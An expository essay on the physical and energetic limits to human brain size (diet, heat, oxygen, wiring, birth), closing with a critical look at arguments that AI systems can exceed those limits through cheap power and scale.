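Brains had therefore reached more than 60 per cent of their modern volume over a million years before the first strong evidence of fire. Wrangham acknowledges that archaeological support for early cooking is lacking. Traces of old campfires can easily disappear, so their absence doesn't prove that *Homo erectus* ate everything raw. Without them, though, the case for early cooking depends on biology alone, and the feeding-time model cannot strengthen it much if other foods could have made up the same energy shortfall.

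Cooking may explain the later growth in brain size better than the earlier growth. Cornélio and colleagues describe brain volume as rising linearly for 4 million years, with no jump when fire appears. However, they plotted the largest known brain of each species against its earliest possible date, which can make large brains look older than they were. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) reports that the increase accelerated and that most of it occurred within species. If so, much of the growth happened late enough for cooked food to have helped supply the energy.

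### Growing a brain over a lifetime

Feeding-time models balance an adult's budget for a single day and leave out what the brain is for. González-Forero and Gardner follow a female from birth and let her brain earn back some of the energy it uses. Her body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age, the model allocates energy to growth as follows:

growth of a tissue = its share of growth energy × (resting metabolic rate − upkeep of all tissues) ÷ energy needed to build a kilogram of it

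The shares evolve by natural selection. A female who puts more energy into her brain early in life has less for the rest of her body, but she becomes more skilled at obtaining food. Skill raises her "energy extraction efficiency", a number between 0 and 1, and her resting metabolic rate is proportional to it. A larger brain can therefore meet its own energy needs if the extra skill brings in enough food. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) gives the upkeep of brain tissue, based on measurements, as 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, or 9.9 watts per kilogram. Most other tissue needs just under 1 watt per kilogram.

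Females in the model obtain energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: against nature alone, against nature with a partner, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the proportions to find those that best produced adults with human brain and body sizes. The best fit was 60 per cent challenges against nature alone, 30 per cent against nature with a partner, 10 per cent against another pair, and almost none against another individual.

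These percentages describe how often an individual faces each kind of challenge, not how much of the brain's growth each one caused. In the best-fitting scenarios, ecological challenges enlarged the brain and social ones reduced it. A female who can rely on a partner's skill gains less from her own. Competition makes food harder to get as rivals become more skilled, and if it is too frequent, investing energy in a brain may bring no net benefit.

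Ecological challenges alone are not enough to produce human-sized brains, since many animals face them without evolving such brains. In the model, brains this large evolve only if the returns on learning diminish slowly, so that a child who already knows a lot still gains a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might have had this effect, because a child surrounded by skilled adults always has something left to learn. But the model does not include culture, and McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls the connection speculative. He also warns that some of the predicted brain sizes are sensitive to details, such as exactly how skill translates into reproductive success.

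González-Forero's 2024 version follows evolution over time and produces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to modern humans. The only things he changes between species are the mixture of challenges, the returns on learning and the way partners' skills combine, while the energy needed per kilogram of brain tissue stays the same. Brains grow in this model because learning becomes more useful, whereas in the cooking hypothesis they grow because energy becomes easier to obtain. Energy still limits brain size, since a brain that doesn't bring in enough food fails to evolve. But an animal with the same energy budget can end up with a small brain or a human-sized one, depending on what it can learn.

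The newer version also implies that natural selection never favoured large brains directly. Selection acts on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and the brain grows as a by-product because its size is genetically correlated with follicle number. This result is partly due to the model's assumptions. It holds survival constant and makes fertility proportional to follicle number, so a larger brain cannot, for instance, help an animal avoid predators. KLI, an Austrian research institute, notes in its summary of later work on the model that confirming the by-product explanation would require comparing it with models that include selection for cognition.

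### Feasible budgets and actual history

A close match between such a model and the fossils is less impressive if the modeller chose the inputs to produce it. *Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that the model has 26 parameters. Data supplied 12 of them and partly determined another two. The researchers set several more by hand, but these had almost no effect on adult size. They adjusted five others until growth during life roughly matched observations. They chose the last three, which specify the mixture of challenges, to best match adult brain and body sizes, so reproducing a human-sized brain is not much of a test of the model.

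The timing of evolution is a better test, because nobody fitted the model to it. If each step of the simulation represents 11,500 years, brains grow from *Homo habilis* size to *Homo heidelbergensis* size in about 1.1 million years. Starting from the origin of *Homo* 2.8 million years ago, they would reach that size about 1.7 million years ago, but in the fossil record they reach it roughly 600,000 years ago. The step length is only illustrative, so the mismatch may be due as much to the conversion into years as to the biology.

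González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose testing many rival models against fossils and childhood brain growth, and keeping those that fit best. That could rule out some models, but two different histories can still produce the same energy budget. In the 2012 model, eight hours of feeding a day can support a human once intake rises from 237 to about 276 kilocalories an hour. The result is the same whether the extra 39 kilocalories came from a cooked root, a raw carcass cut up with stone flakes, or food that someone else had gathered. Only physical remains such as hearths and cut-marked bones can show which it was.

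## Physical limits: heat, blood supply, distance and birth

Even with unlimited food, hominins with larger brains would have had to cool them, supply them with oxygen, connect their parts and give birth to infants with larger heads. If any of these had been impossible for brains much above 1.4 kilograms, richer food could not have made human brains much larger than they are.

### How blood cools the brain

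Almost all the power a brain uses ends up as heat. A 1,400-gram brain that uses 17 watts has a power density (power released as heat per unit of volume or area) of about 12 milliwatts per cubic centimetre, roughly ten times the average for the resting body.

Heat would escape far too slowly if it had to reach the scalp by conduction. In an evenly heated ball, the centre is hotter than the surface by

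temperature difference = power density × radius² ÷ (6 × conductivity)

A ball the size of a human brain has a radius of about 7 centimetres, and brain tissue has a conductivity of about 0.5 watts per metre per degree. The centre would therefore be about 20 °C hotter than the surface, which would kill the tissue.

Blood prevents this. It enters the brain at the temperature of the body's core, warms slightly on the way through, and carries the heat back to the rest of the body, which loses it through the skin and lungs:

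heat removed = blood flow × heat capacity of blood × rise in temperature

A flow of 750 millilitres a minute is 12.5 millilitres a second, and it takes about 3.8 joules to warm a millilitre of blood by one degree. The blood therefore removes 47.5 watts for each degree it warms. It has to warm by only 0.42 °C to remove 20 watts, and by 0.36 °C to remove 17 watts.

Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, also included heat loss through the scalp and calculated that the deep brain is 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than arterial blood. This difference is smaller than the simple calculation gives, mainly because he counted only the heat from ion pumps in the grey matter, about 5.5 watts in humans. Cooling from outside affects only the outer few millimetres of a human brain but reaches the middle of a mouse's.

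In Karbowski's model, blood warms the human brain overall, because the scalp loses about twice as much heat as the pumps produce. That result depends on the low figure for heat production. The model also gives the scalp no blood supply of its own, so the brain's blood has to replace all the heat the scalp loses. For the deep brain, where overheating is the danger, the model agrees with the simple calculation that blood cools the tissue.

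### Heat in a larger brain

Volume grows faster than surface area, so a large object that produces heat throughout is usually harder to cool than a small one. The brain mostly avoids this problem because its blood supply grows too. Heat production follows the 0.86 exponent for brain energy use from *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*. Karbowski's 2009 paper adds that blood flow per unit of volume falls with only the 0.10 power, based on six mammals, so total flow rises with the 0.90 power. Applied to a brain whose blood warms by 0.42 °C, these exponents give:

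| Brain volume | Heat produced | Surface area | Heat per unit of surface | Blood flow | Blood warms by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | 0.41 °C |
| 10 times | 7.2 times | 4.6 times | 1.6 times | 7.9 times | 0.38 °C |
| 100 times | 52 times | 22 times | 2.4 times | 63 times | 0.35 °C |

A brain cooled through its surface would get hotter as it grew, whereas one cooled by blood stays at about the same temperature.

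Heat production rises slowly with brain size, perhaps partly because neurons in larger brains fire less often. Karbowski estimates from glucose use that neurons fire an average of 1.7 times a second in humans and 6.2 times in mice. But Herculano-Houzel's estimate that each neuron uses a fixed amount of energy implies that heat production rises more steeply in primates. If a brain ten times larger produced ten times the heat and had 7.9 times the blood flow, its blood would warm by 0.53 °C, which is still harmless.

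Karbowski also calculated how far real brains are from overheating. Damage begins at about 42 °C, so he allowed the brain to be at most 5 °C warmer than the blood. Thin fibres have more membrane for their volume, so they need more ion pumping and produce more heat. Even at the firing rate that produces the most heat, the fibres would have to average about 0.05 micrometres across to reach the limit, and the real average is about 0.45. Brain size barely affected this limit. He concludes that brains could in principle be heavier than 5 kilograms, which he takes to be the weight of the largest known brain.

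Very fast firing would not overheat the brain either, because sodium would build up inside the neurons faster than the pumps could remove it. This would shrink the difference in concentration across the membrane, so each ion would take less work to pump out. In the model, the human brain never gets more than about 0.6 °C warmer than the blood. But the safety margin shrinks in a fever or a hot climate, when the blood arrives warmer.

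### The radiator hypothesis and warmer bodies

The anthropologist Dean Falk proposed in 1990 that heat had limited the size of hominin brains until a better cooling system evolved. According to Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), she hypothesized that a "cranial radiator" of blood vessels gave the cerebral cortex additional cooling, which allowed the brain to grow. In her hypothesis, the radiator was a "prime releaser" of brain growth, the role Aiello gave to diet.

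Given the heat balance, growing brains seem unlikely to have needed a radiator. Doubling the brain's heat production with no change in blood flow would raise the temperature difference from about 0.4 to 0.8 °C, and a modest increase in flow would cancel that rise. Hofman thinks heat and energy supply alone are unlikely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size. A radiator could still have helped a hominin that ran in the midday sun, because its arterial blood might have reached 40 °C, leaving a margin of only 2 degrees. But that heat would have come from the muscles, so a small brain would have needed the same protection.

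Body temperature might also have affected brain size by changing how much food an animal could find. Lingam (2022), in *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, added temperature to Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's feeding-time model. In his version, each additional degree raises the energy needs of body and brain by about 8 per cent, but the energy gained per hour of feeding by about 21 per cent. A human on raw food who needs 9.3 hours of feeding a day at 37 °C would need only 7.4 at 39 °C. With feeding fixed at 8 hours a day, warming a 70-kilogram body by 1.3 °C increases the neurons it can support from 34 billion to 85 billion.

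These results depend on intake rising faster with temperature than needs do. If the two rose at the same rate, body temperature would not affect feeding time. Lingam had no data for primates, so his figure for intake comes from warm-blooded land vertebrates in general. He also considers a higher estimate of how steeply mammals' needs rise with temperature, which would make the feeding day at 39 °C about 7.9 hours.

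There is also little reason to think that early hominins were warmer than modern humans. Chimpanzees and Bornean orangutans have nearly the same body temperature as humans, and western lowland gorillas are about 1.5 °C cooler than Lingam's 37 °C baseline. Lingam accepts that the simplest assumption is that hominin temperature never changed, in which case it explains none of the growth in brain size. He also cites reports that human body temperature has fallen by 0.6 °C in about 150 years, which would show that it can change quickly, but measurement methods also changed over that period.

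### Oxygen runs out before the brain overheats

The blood that cools the brain also supplies its oxygen, and that oxygen limits how much heat the brain can produce. A millilitre of arterial blood carries about 0.2 millilitres of oxygen. Burning glucose with all of it would release 4.2 joules, enough to warm that blood by 1.1 °C. If blood arrives at 37 °C, the brain would run out of oxygen before it could heat itself to 42 °C by burning fuel.

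The human brain uses about a third of the oxygen that reaches it. If blood flow stayed the same, the brain could at most triple its power consumption. The practical limit is well below that, because oxygen moves from capillaries into tissue only while the blood holds more of it than the tissue does. A much larger brain therefore needs more blood flow.

Mammals with larger brains do seem to get the blood supply they need. Karbowski (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism and Blood Flow*, found that blood flow and capillary length per cortical neuron are about the same across mammals. Hofman points out that blood vessels take up only about 4 per cent of the human brain's volume, and argues that the heart and arteries could evolve to deliver more blood at higher pressure.

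*Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) argues that parts of the human cortex have outgrown their oxygen supply. The association cortex, which combines information from several senses, expanded more than the rest of the cortex during human evolution, but it has fewer small blood vessels than the main sensory areas. It also uses more glucose than its oxygen consumption can account for. In part of the prefrontal cortex, nearly a quarter of the glucose is not burned with oxygen, compared with almost none outside the association cortex. Luppi and colleagues infer that the expanded regions are short of oxygen and compensate by breaking down glucose without it.

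Breaking down glucose without oxygen would add little energy. A glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP with oxygen but only 2 without. If a region burns 75 of every 100 glucose molecules with oxygen and breaks down the other 25 without it, the 75 yield 2,250 molecules of ATP and the 25 yield 50, about 2 per cent of the total.

Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that the oxygen shortage is an inference, and that cells may process glucose this way for other reasons, such as to provide building materials for new synapses. Blood leaving the brain still holds about two-thirds of its oxygen, so the brain as a whole isn't short of oxygen, although a particular region might be.

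Even if they are right, the oxygen shortage did not stop the cortex from growing. In their account, low oxygen reduced myelin in the association cortex and kept the cortex able to form new connections into adulthood, which helped people learn and obtain more food. Oxygen is a more plausible limit than heat if a brain's blood supply stays fixed, but there is little sign that it did during human evolution.

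### Distance and Hofman's upper limit

A larger brain also has to connect neurons that are farther apart. Linking each of U units directly to every other takes U × (U − 1) one-way connections, so 10 units need 90 and 20 units need 380. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting each unit to a smaller fraction of the others. Thicker axons or more myelin can speed up the remaining long connections, but both take up space. Speed in an axon without myelin rises with the square root of its diameter, so doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide. White matter, which contains the long-range wiring, makes up about 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and 35 per cent in humans, according to Hofman. A still larger brain would need even more of its volume for wiring, or would have slower signals and sparser connections.

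Hofman uses this trend to estimate the largest useful size for a brain built like ours. Among monkeys, apes and humans, he found that the grey matter of the cortex rises with the 0.985 power of brain volume (V) and the white matter with the 1.241 power. The volume left for the cerebellum, brain stem and other structures is therefore

remaining volume = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

where a and b are constants. The white matter grows fastest, so the remaining volume first rises and then falls. It peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of about 3,500, and reaches zero at about 8,750, when the brain would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring. Hofman takes the peak as the point at which processing capacity is greatest. That is about two and a half times the volume of a human brain.

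This estimate assumes that brains larger than ours, which are already the largest in the data, would keep the primate design and scaling trends. It also assumes that a brain's capacity starts to fall when the volume outside the cortex does, which is plausible but untested. The peak is very sensitive to the slope for white matter, which Hofman gives as 1.241 ± 0.020. If the white matter of a 100-cubic-centimetre monkey brain is held at 22 per cent, a slope of 1.261 puts the peak at about 2,500 cubic centimetres and a slope of 1.221 puts it at about 5,400. This whole range is well above the human size, so the calculation is better evidence that humans are below the limit than of where the limit is.

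Hofman also cites a model predicting that the area through which fibres enter and leave the folds of the cortex would stop growing at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, and an estimate by Cochrane and colleagues that processing ability would peak at about twice the present volume. They put the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below that peak. On those figures, doubling the brain would improve its processing by only 25 to 43 per cent, while its energy use would rise by at least 80 per cent. Distance would then limit brain size by making extra tissue less useful, long before it made a larger brain impossible. Abundant food would not remove this limit, because it comes from the brain's design.

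### Birth

Human babies are born with unusually undeveloped brains. According to *Take it to the limit*, a newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates. If the mother's brain weighs 1,350 grams, her baby's weighs about 380 grams. At the usual primate proportion it would weigh about 580 grams, and the baby's head would be about 15 per cent wider.

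The traditional explanation for the timing of human birth is the obstetrical dilemma, a term introduced by the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn. On this account, upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis but larger brains needed a wide birth canal, so humans evolved to give birth before the baby's head grew too large.

Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) argued that the mother's metabolism determines when pregnancy ends. A growing fetus needs more energy each week, and their hypothesis is that labour begins when this need approaches the most the mother can supply. *Genetic studies of gestational duration and preterm birth* adds that this metabolic stress would trigger birth through hormones. According to *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties*, the idea goes back to Robert Martin.

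Dunsworth and colleagues pointed out that, allowing for the mother's size, human pregnancy lasts longer than in our closest relatives, and the baby has a larger brain and body. Warrener and colleagues found in experiments that women's slightly wider hips did not make walking less efficient, which weakens the claim that walking kept the pelvis narrow. However, *There is an obstetrical dilemma* replies that a pregnancy of normal length is compatible with a pelvic limit, because several factors could have influenced when birth happens.

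*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* reports that mothers reach their highest sustained metabolic rate while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy. This is a problem for the energy explanation, because if birth came when the mother could supply no more energy, she should not be able to supply more afterwards. Perhaps the placenta cannot deliver energy as fast as breastfeeding can, but that would limit transfer, not the mother's total supply.

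There is also direct evidence that the width of the birth canal matters. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* cites a large study of participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. Narrower birth canals were associated with more emergency caesareans and obstructed labours, but fewer pelvic floor disorders. Wider ones were associated with slower walking and more hip arthritis. The width was also 25 to 40 per cent heritable, so natural selection could act on it. These are correlations in a modern population, but they would be expected if some selection pressures favoured a wider pelvis and others a narrower one.

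Researchers disagree about whether fossils show that the pelvis restricted birth before brains became large. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* modelled australopithecine births and found that, on average, mothers could not have delivered babies with the brain proportions of newborn apes. *Cooperative Breeding* instead dates the human pattern of postnatal brain growth to millions of years after hominins began to walk upright.

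Both explanations can be correct. *Humans as inverted bats* argues that researchers have wrongly treated some of these hypotheses as rivals, because one kind explains what triggers birth and another explains why the birth canal is narrow. More food for the mother would relax a metabolic limit but would not widen her pelvis.

Neither explanation sets a maximum for the adult brain, because a brain can grow after birth. A human brain grows about 3.6-fold between birth and adulthood. If the newborn's brain had to stay at 380 grams, an adult brain of 2,700 grams would require sevenfold growth. The child would probably be helpless for longer and would need more food from its parents and other carers. Much of the difficulty would therefore shift from giving birth to feeding children, which human ancestors made easier by sharing food and care.

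### Elephants and whales

Some animals have much heavier brains than humans do. An African elephant's brain weighs between 4 and 5 kilograms and a sperm whale's about 7.8. If power use rises with brain mass to the power of 0.86, scaling up from the human brain's 17 watts gives roughly 47 watts for the elephant's brain and 74 for the whale's. By Kleiber's law, a 5-tonne elephant has a basal metabolic rate of about 2,000 watts, so its brain would use about 2 per cent of that.

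Brains can therefore be physically heavier than the human brain. Mammals can cool a brain several times as heavy, supply it with blood and give birth to offspring that will grow one. The sperm whale's brain is more than twice as large as Hofman's optimum, though that optimum applies only to brains with primate proportions. But elephants and whales have huge hearts and wide birth canals, so they don't show that a 60-kilogram woman could bear and feed a child whose brain would grow to 5 kilograms.

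They also don't show what such a brain could do for a primate, because brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but about 98 per cent were in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex was twice as heavy as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans. The elephant therefore shows that a heavier cortex is possible, but not that an animal can support more cortical neurons than humans have.

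Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the 16 billion in humans. Whale counts depend heavily on the method and come from very few animals, but if this one is roughly right, the human number is not the upper limit for a mammal. It would also mean that the number of cortical neurons does not by itself determine what a species can do, since pilot whales have no known equivalent of human language or technology. Living in water without hands may explain part of that difference, and the way the neurons are connected may explain more.

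No living species has a 5-kilogram brain with neurons packed as tightly as a primate's. At human density, such a brain would have about 285 billion neurons. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, it would use about 83 watts, nearly as much as a whole human body at rest. Blood could carry away the resulting heat if its flow rose in proportion, but a hunter-gatherer with this brain would have to find roughly 1,200 more kilocalories of food every day.

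## The argument that machines can buy their way past the limit

A 5-kilogram brain would need an extra 1,200 kilocalories a day, which would be a heavy burden for a hunter-gatherer. The owner of a machine could buy the same energy as 1.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity for about 13 cents, at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour. Several writers on AI conclude from contrasts like this that whatever stopped the human brain from growing will not stop machines.

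### The premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Brains stopped growing because more tissue had become too costly, not because it had stopped being useful.
2. Animals paid for brain tissue with food and with lost offspring.
3. People buy a machine's power, and can raise it by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
4. More computation produces more intelligence.
5. Human intelligence is therefore not a ceiling for machines, even for machines far less efficient per watt than a brain.

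The biological evidence is strongest on food and offspring. For example, large-brained guppies had fewer young, and Isler and van Schaik proposed a gray ceiling for apes.

The evidence that energy needs, rather than a lack of benefits, stopped brain growth is much weaker. González-Forero's simulated brains grow because learning becomes more useful, not because tissue needs less energy. Longer distances between neurons may also reduce the value of extra tissue. Energy needs and a lack of further benefits could easily have limited the human brain together.

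People can plainly buy electricity up to some scale, and biology has no bearing on that. But the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that a superintelligent machine would need more electricity than an industrial country has. Biology gives the least support to the link between computation and intelligence, since no primate has ever had a 5-kilogram brain. The evidence for that link has to come mainly from what larger AI systems have achieved.

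### Evolution's optimum and ours

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when people can hope to improve on an evolved body. They proposed a test that they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved it? They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs:** evolution balanced costs and benefits for one environment, and people now live in another.
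- **Value discordance:** evolution favoured surviving offspring, but people also want other things.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** people have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

The brain is one of their main examples of changed trade-offs. A larger brain required hunter-gatherers to find more food and made birth more dangerous. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A treatment that slightly increased brain growth before birth, or prolonged it in infancy, might therefore benefit people today even if it would have harmed our ancestors.

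Bostrom and Sandberg also cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans. In an updated version of the chapter, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe give about 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that brain size accounts for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people. The correlation fits the idea that more tissue helps, but doesn't show how much a given person would gain from a larger brain.

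Their test also identifies cases where plentiful food is not enough. A drug that reduced sleep might harm even a well-fed person, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists poorly understand its other functions. The same caution applies to brain size if signal delays helped to limit it.

Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about enhancing humans, so applying their argument to machines takes a further step. They point out that fitting a car with new wheels is much easier than designing a car. Someone who enlarges a human brain keeps evolution's design, but someone who builds an AI system has to supply one. Changed trade-offs explain why 20 watts need not be the best amount of power for a mind, but an engineer still has to work out how to make good use of 20 megawatts.

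The other two answers apply to machines more directly. Bostrom and colleagues argue that evolution never selected specifically for formal mathematics or literacy, so fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve both. An AI developer can train a system on mathematics from the start. On restrictions, Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that evolution was limited to living cells and that organisms have to construct themselves from the inside, neither of which applies to chips made in a factory.

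### Machines the size of buildings

Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the third chapter, he argued that machines could have many more components than a brain because they don't have to fit inside a skull. He also expected their components to work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster.

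AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* names skull volume and metabolism as the most obvious limits on an animal's number of neurons. Cooling, development time and signal delays may also matter in larger brains. The website *plenty of room above us* also contrasts biological brains with AI systems, which it suggests could be as large as buildings or cities.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a more cautious version of the argument. It lists energy among many constraints on the human brain, along with cell count, memory and communication speed, and claims only that other possible minds would be free of some or all of them. That claim is much easier to defend than a prediction about what a larger machine could do.

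Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, put numbers on the contrast in a podcast, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025):

| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signalling frequency | 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
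| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He compared thinking to lifting and seeing, where cranes and telescopes already far outdo people.

The comparison with cranes assumes the point in dispute. A crane that exerts ten times the force can lift ten times the weight as a matter of physical law, but nobody knows of a similar law for thought. Legg himself expects machines to surpass people as researchers learn more about how to build intelligent systems, so he does not expect power alone to be enough.

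The ratios also describe a whole building, which may run many copies of an AI system at once. If a 200-megawatt site ran 10,000 copies, each would have 20 kilowatts, or a thousand times a brain's power, compared with ten million times for the whole site. Multiplying the four ratios together would be a mistake, because the higher frequency and the greater mass of equipment depend partly on the extra power.

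Signal speed is a clearer advantage, because it lets a machine grow large without becoming slow. By Legg's figures, a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain but only a microsecond to cross a 300-metre building. The signal in the building travels 2,000 times as far in 1/5,000 of the time.

AI Impacts calculates how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. An electronic system could be about the size of a dwarf planet, while a brain could be at most 0.11 cubic metres, or 80 times the volume of a human brain. The limit for brains depends heavily on the assumed speed of nerve signals. For a spherical brain, 0.11 cubic metres implies about 120 metres a second. At Legg's figure of 30 metres a second, the largest brain would be under 1.8 litres, only slightly larger than ours. Signal delay might therefore have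 been a serious obstacle to larger brains.

### Advantages that do not depend on metabolism

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, make a broader case for machines. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and including Legg, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as a typical person. ASI (artificial superintelligence) means one that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. They list six advantages of digital intelligence that they expect to grow with more or faster compute:

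| Advantage | What a digital system can do |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books within seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Run more steps one after another, or more at the same time |
| Working memory and memorisation | Hold far more in mind, and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | Move to a different computer, such as a more powerful or more energy-efficient one |
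| Lossless replication | Copy both its program and its memories, then pause or restart the copies |
| Sharing of experience | Pass recorded experience or learning signals directly to other copies |

None of these advantages is about power, size or metabolism, although running more compute takes more electricity. Genewein and colleagues mention energy as a possible disadvantage of digital computation, because analog computation, which uses continuously varying signals, could in principle be more efficient.

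Their case would therefore hold even if the first premise were false. If human brains had stopped growing only because more tissue would have been useless, a machine could still copy everything it had learned, which no human can do however much energy they consume.

*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts large AI models use in training, and describes the gap as many orders of magnitude. Copying also changes this comparison, because a developer trains a model once and can then run many copies of it.

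Suppose that training a model takes 20 megawatts for 90 days, or 43,200 megawatt-hours (round numbers, for illustration). A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training would use about 12,000 times as much. Divided among a million copies of the model, that is 43 kilowatt-hours each, about an eightieth of the human figure. The copies can do a million pieces of work at once, although they all know the same things and so are worth less than a million people with different educations.

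Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems working together count. They are less sure how much extra compute helps. Brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and progress has come from better ways of searching. Running more copies of a system doesn't make any of them more intelligent, although an organisation of copies may achieve more than a single copy could. Similarly, a system that only runs ten times faster produces answers the slower one could have reached in ten times as long.

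A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that even groups gain much from size. By their count, the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while significant advances per scientist fell by about as much, which would mean that the total rate of advances barely changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, in which case the extra scientists may have kept progress going. We can't tell from discovery counts which explanation is right, and the commenter had not published the data.

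### What a thousandfold saving would buy

A toy model shows how much depends on the returns to computation. It is an illustration, not fitted to any data. Let N be the number of units of computation, which could be neurons or processors. Suppose that N units bring a benefit of b ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and cost c each:

net benefit = b ln N − cN

The next unit adds a benefit of about b/N, so it is worth adding units until b/N falls to c, which makes the best size N = b/c. If units become a thousand times cheaper, the best size becomes a thousand times larger, but the benefit rises by only b ln 1,000, or about 6.9b. Total spending doesn't change, because the owner has a thousand times as many units at a thousandth of the price.

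Whether 6.9b is a large gain depends on how much extra brain tissue did for human ancestors. Tripling N adds b ln 3, or about 1.1b, so a thousandfold increase equals a little over six triplings. Six more triplings would be an enormous gain if tripling the hominin brain accounts for the difference between an ape and a human, but each tripling is worth much less if, as Yudkowsky thinks, better wiring accounts for most of that difference.

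A logarithm is only one way for returns to diminish. In the earlier toy model of brain size, the next unit brings a benefit of k/N^s, and a larger s means that returns diminish faster. Setting s to 1 gives the logarithm. The table shows what happens for other values when units become a thousand times cheaper. Added benefit is a multiple of what the owner was already spending:

| s | Best size grows | Added benefit |
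|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million times | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 6.9 |
| 2 | 32 times | 0.97 |
| 4 | 5.6 times | 0.33 |

If s is 4, even free computation would add value equal to only a third of what the owner was spending before. Cheap power makes a large machine affordable, but it is much better than a small one only if returns diminish slowly.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, capabilities would improve by the same amount every year if they rise with the logarithm of compute, or grow tenfold every year if they rise in proportion to it. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or something in between.

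Cornélio and colleagues' model also shows that cheap energy does not necessarily make computation cheap. In the model, a hominin gathers 500 kilocalories an hour. An hour's pay at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 buys 81 kilowatt-hours of electricity at $0.09 each, or about 69,000 kilocalories, roughly 140 times as much. But if a machine needed 10,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same computation, paying for that energy would take about 70 times as many hours of work as the forager would need to fuel the brain.

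Such a machine could still be worth building on a large scale because many people can share it. A brain has to run on what one body can eat and digest, and it mostly benefits its owner and a few relatives. A company can sell the output of one machine to a million customers. In the model, this makes b up to a million times larger, which easily outweighs units that are 70 times as costly. The argument about machines therefore depends at least as much on pooling money as on the price of energy.

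### How inefficient would the machine be?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that energy puts human-like machines far out of reach. He calculated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times the 10 watts he gave for the brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years if each doubling took three years.

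Sandberg replied that the answer depends almost entirely on how much computation one attributes to the brain. He took 25 billionths of a joule as the average energy per operation for the world's computers, many of which were old. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. He also cited evidence that efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years, which would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63.

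Other assumptions give much lower estimates. Sandberg cites a median of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain, from one collection of estimates. The best graphics processor he mentions used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, so matching that median would take 40 megawatts. Nvidia says its A100 processor, from 2020, can do up to 624 trillion lower-precision operations a second on 250 watts. With A100s, the estimate falls to 400 kilowatts, 20,000 times the brain's power. These figures leave out cooling and other equipment. Sandberg warns that this method "will give you any answer you want", and the brain estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

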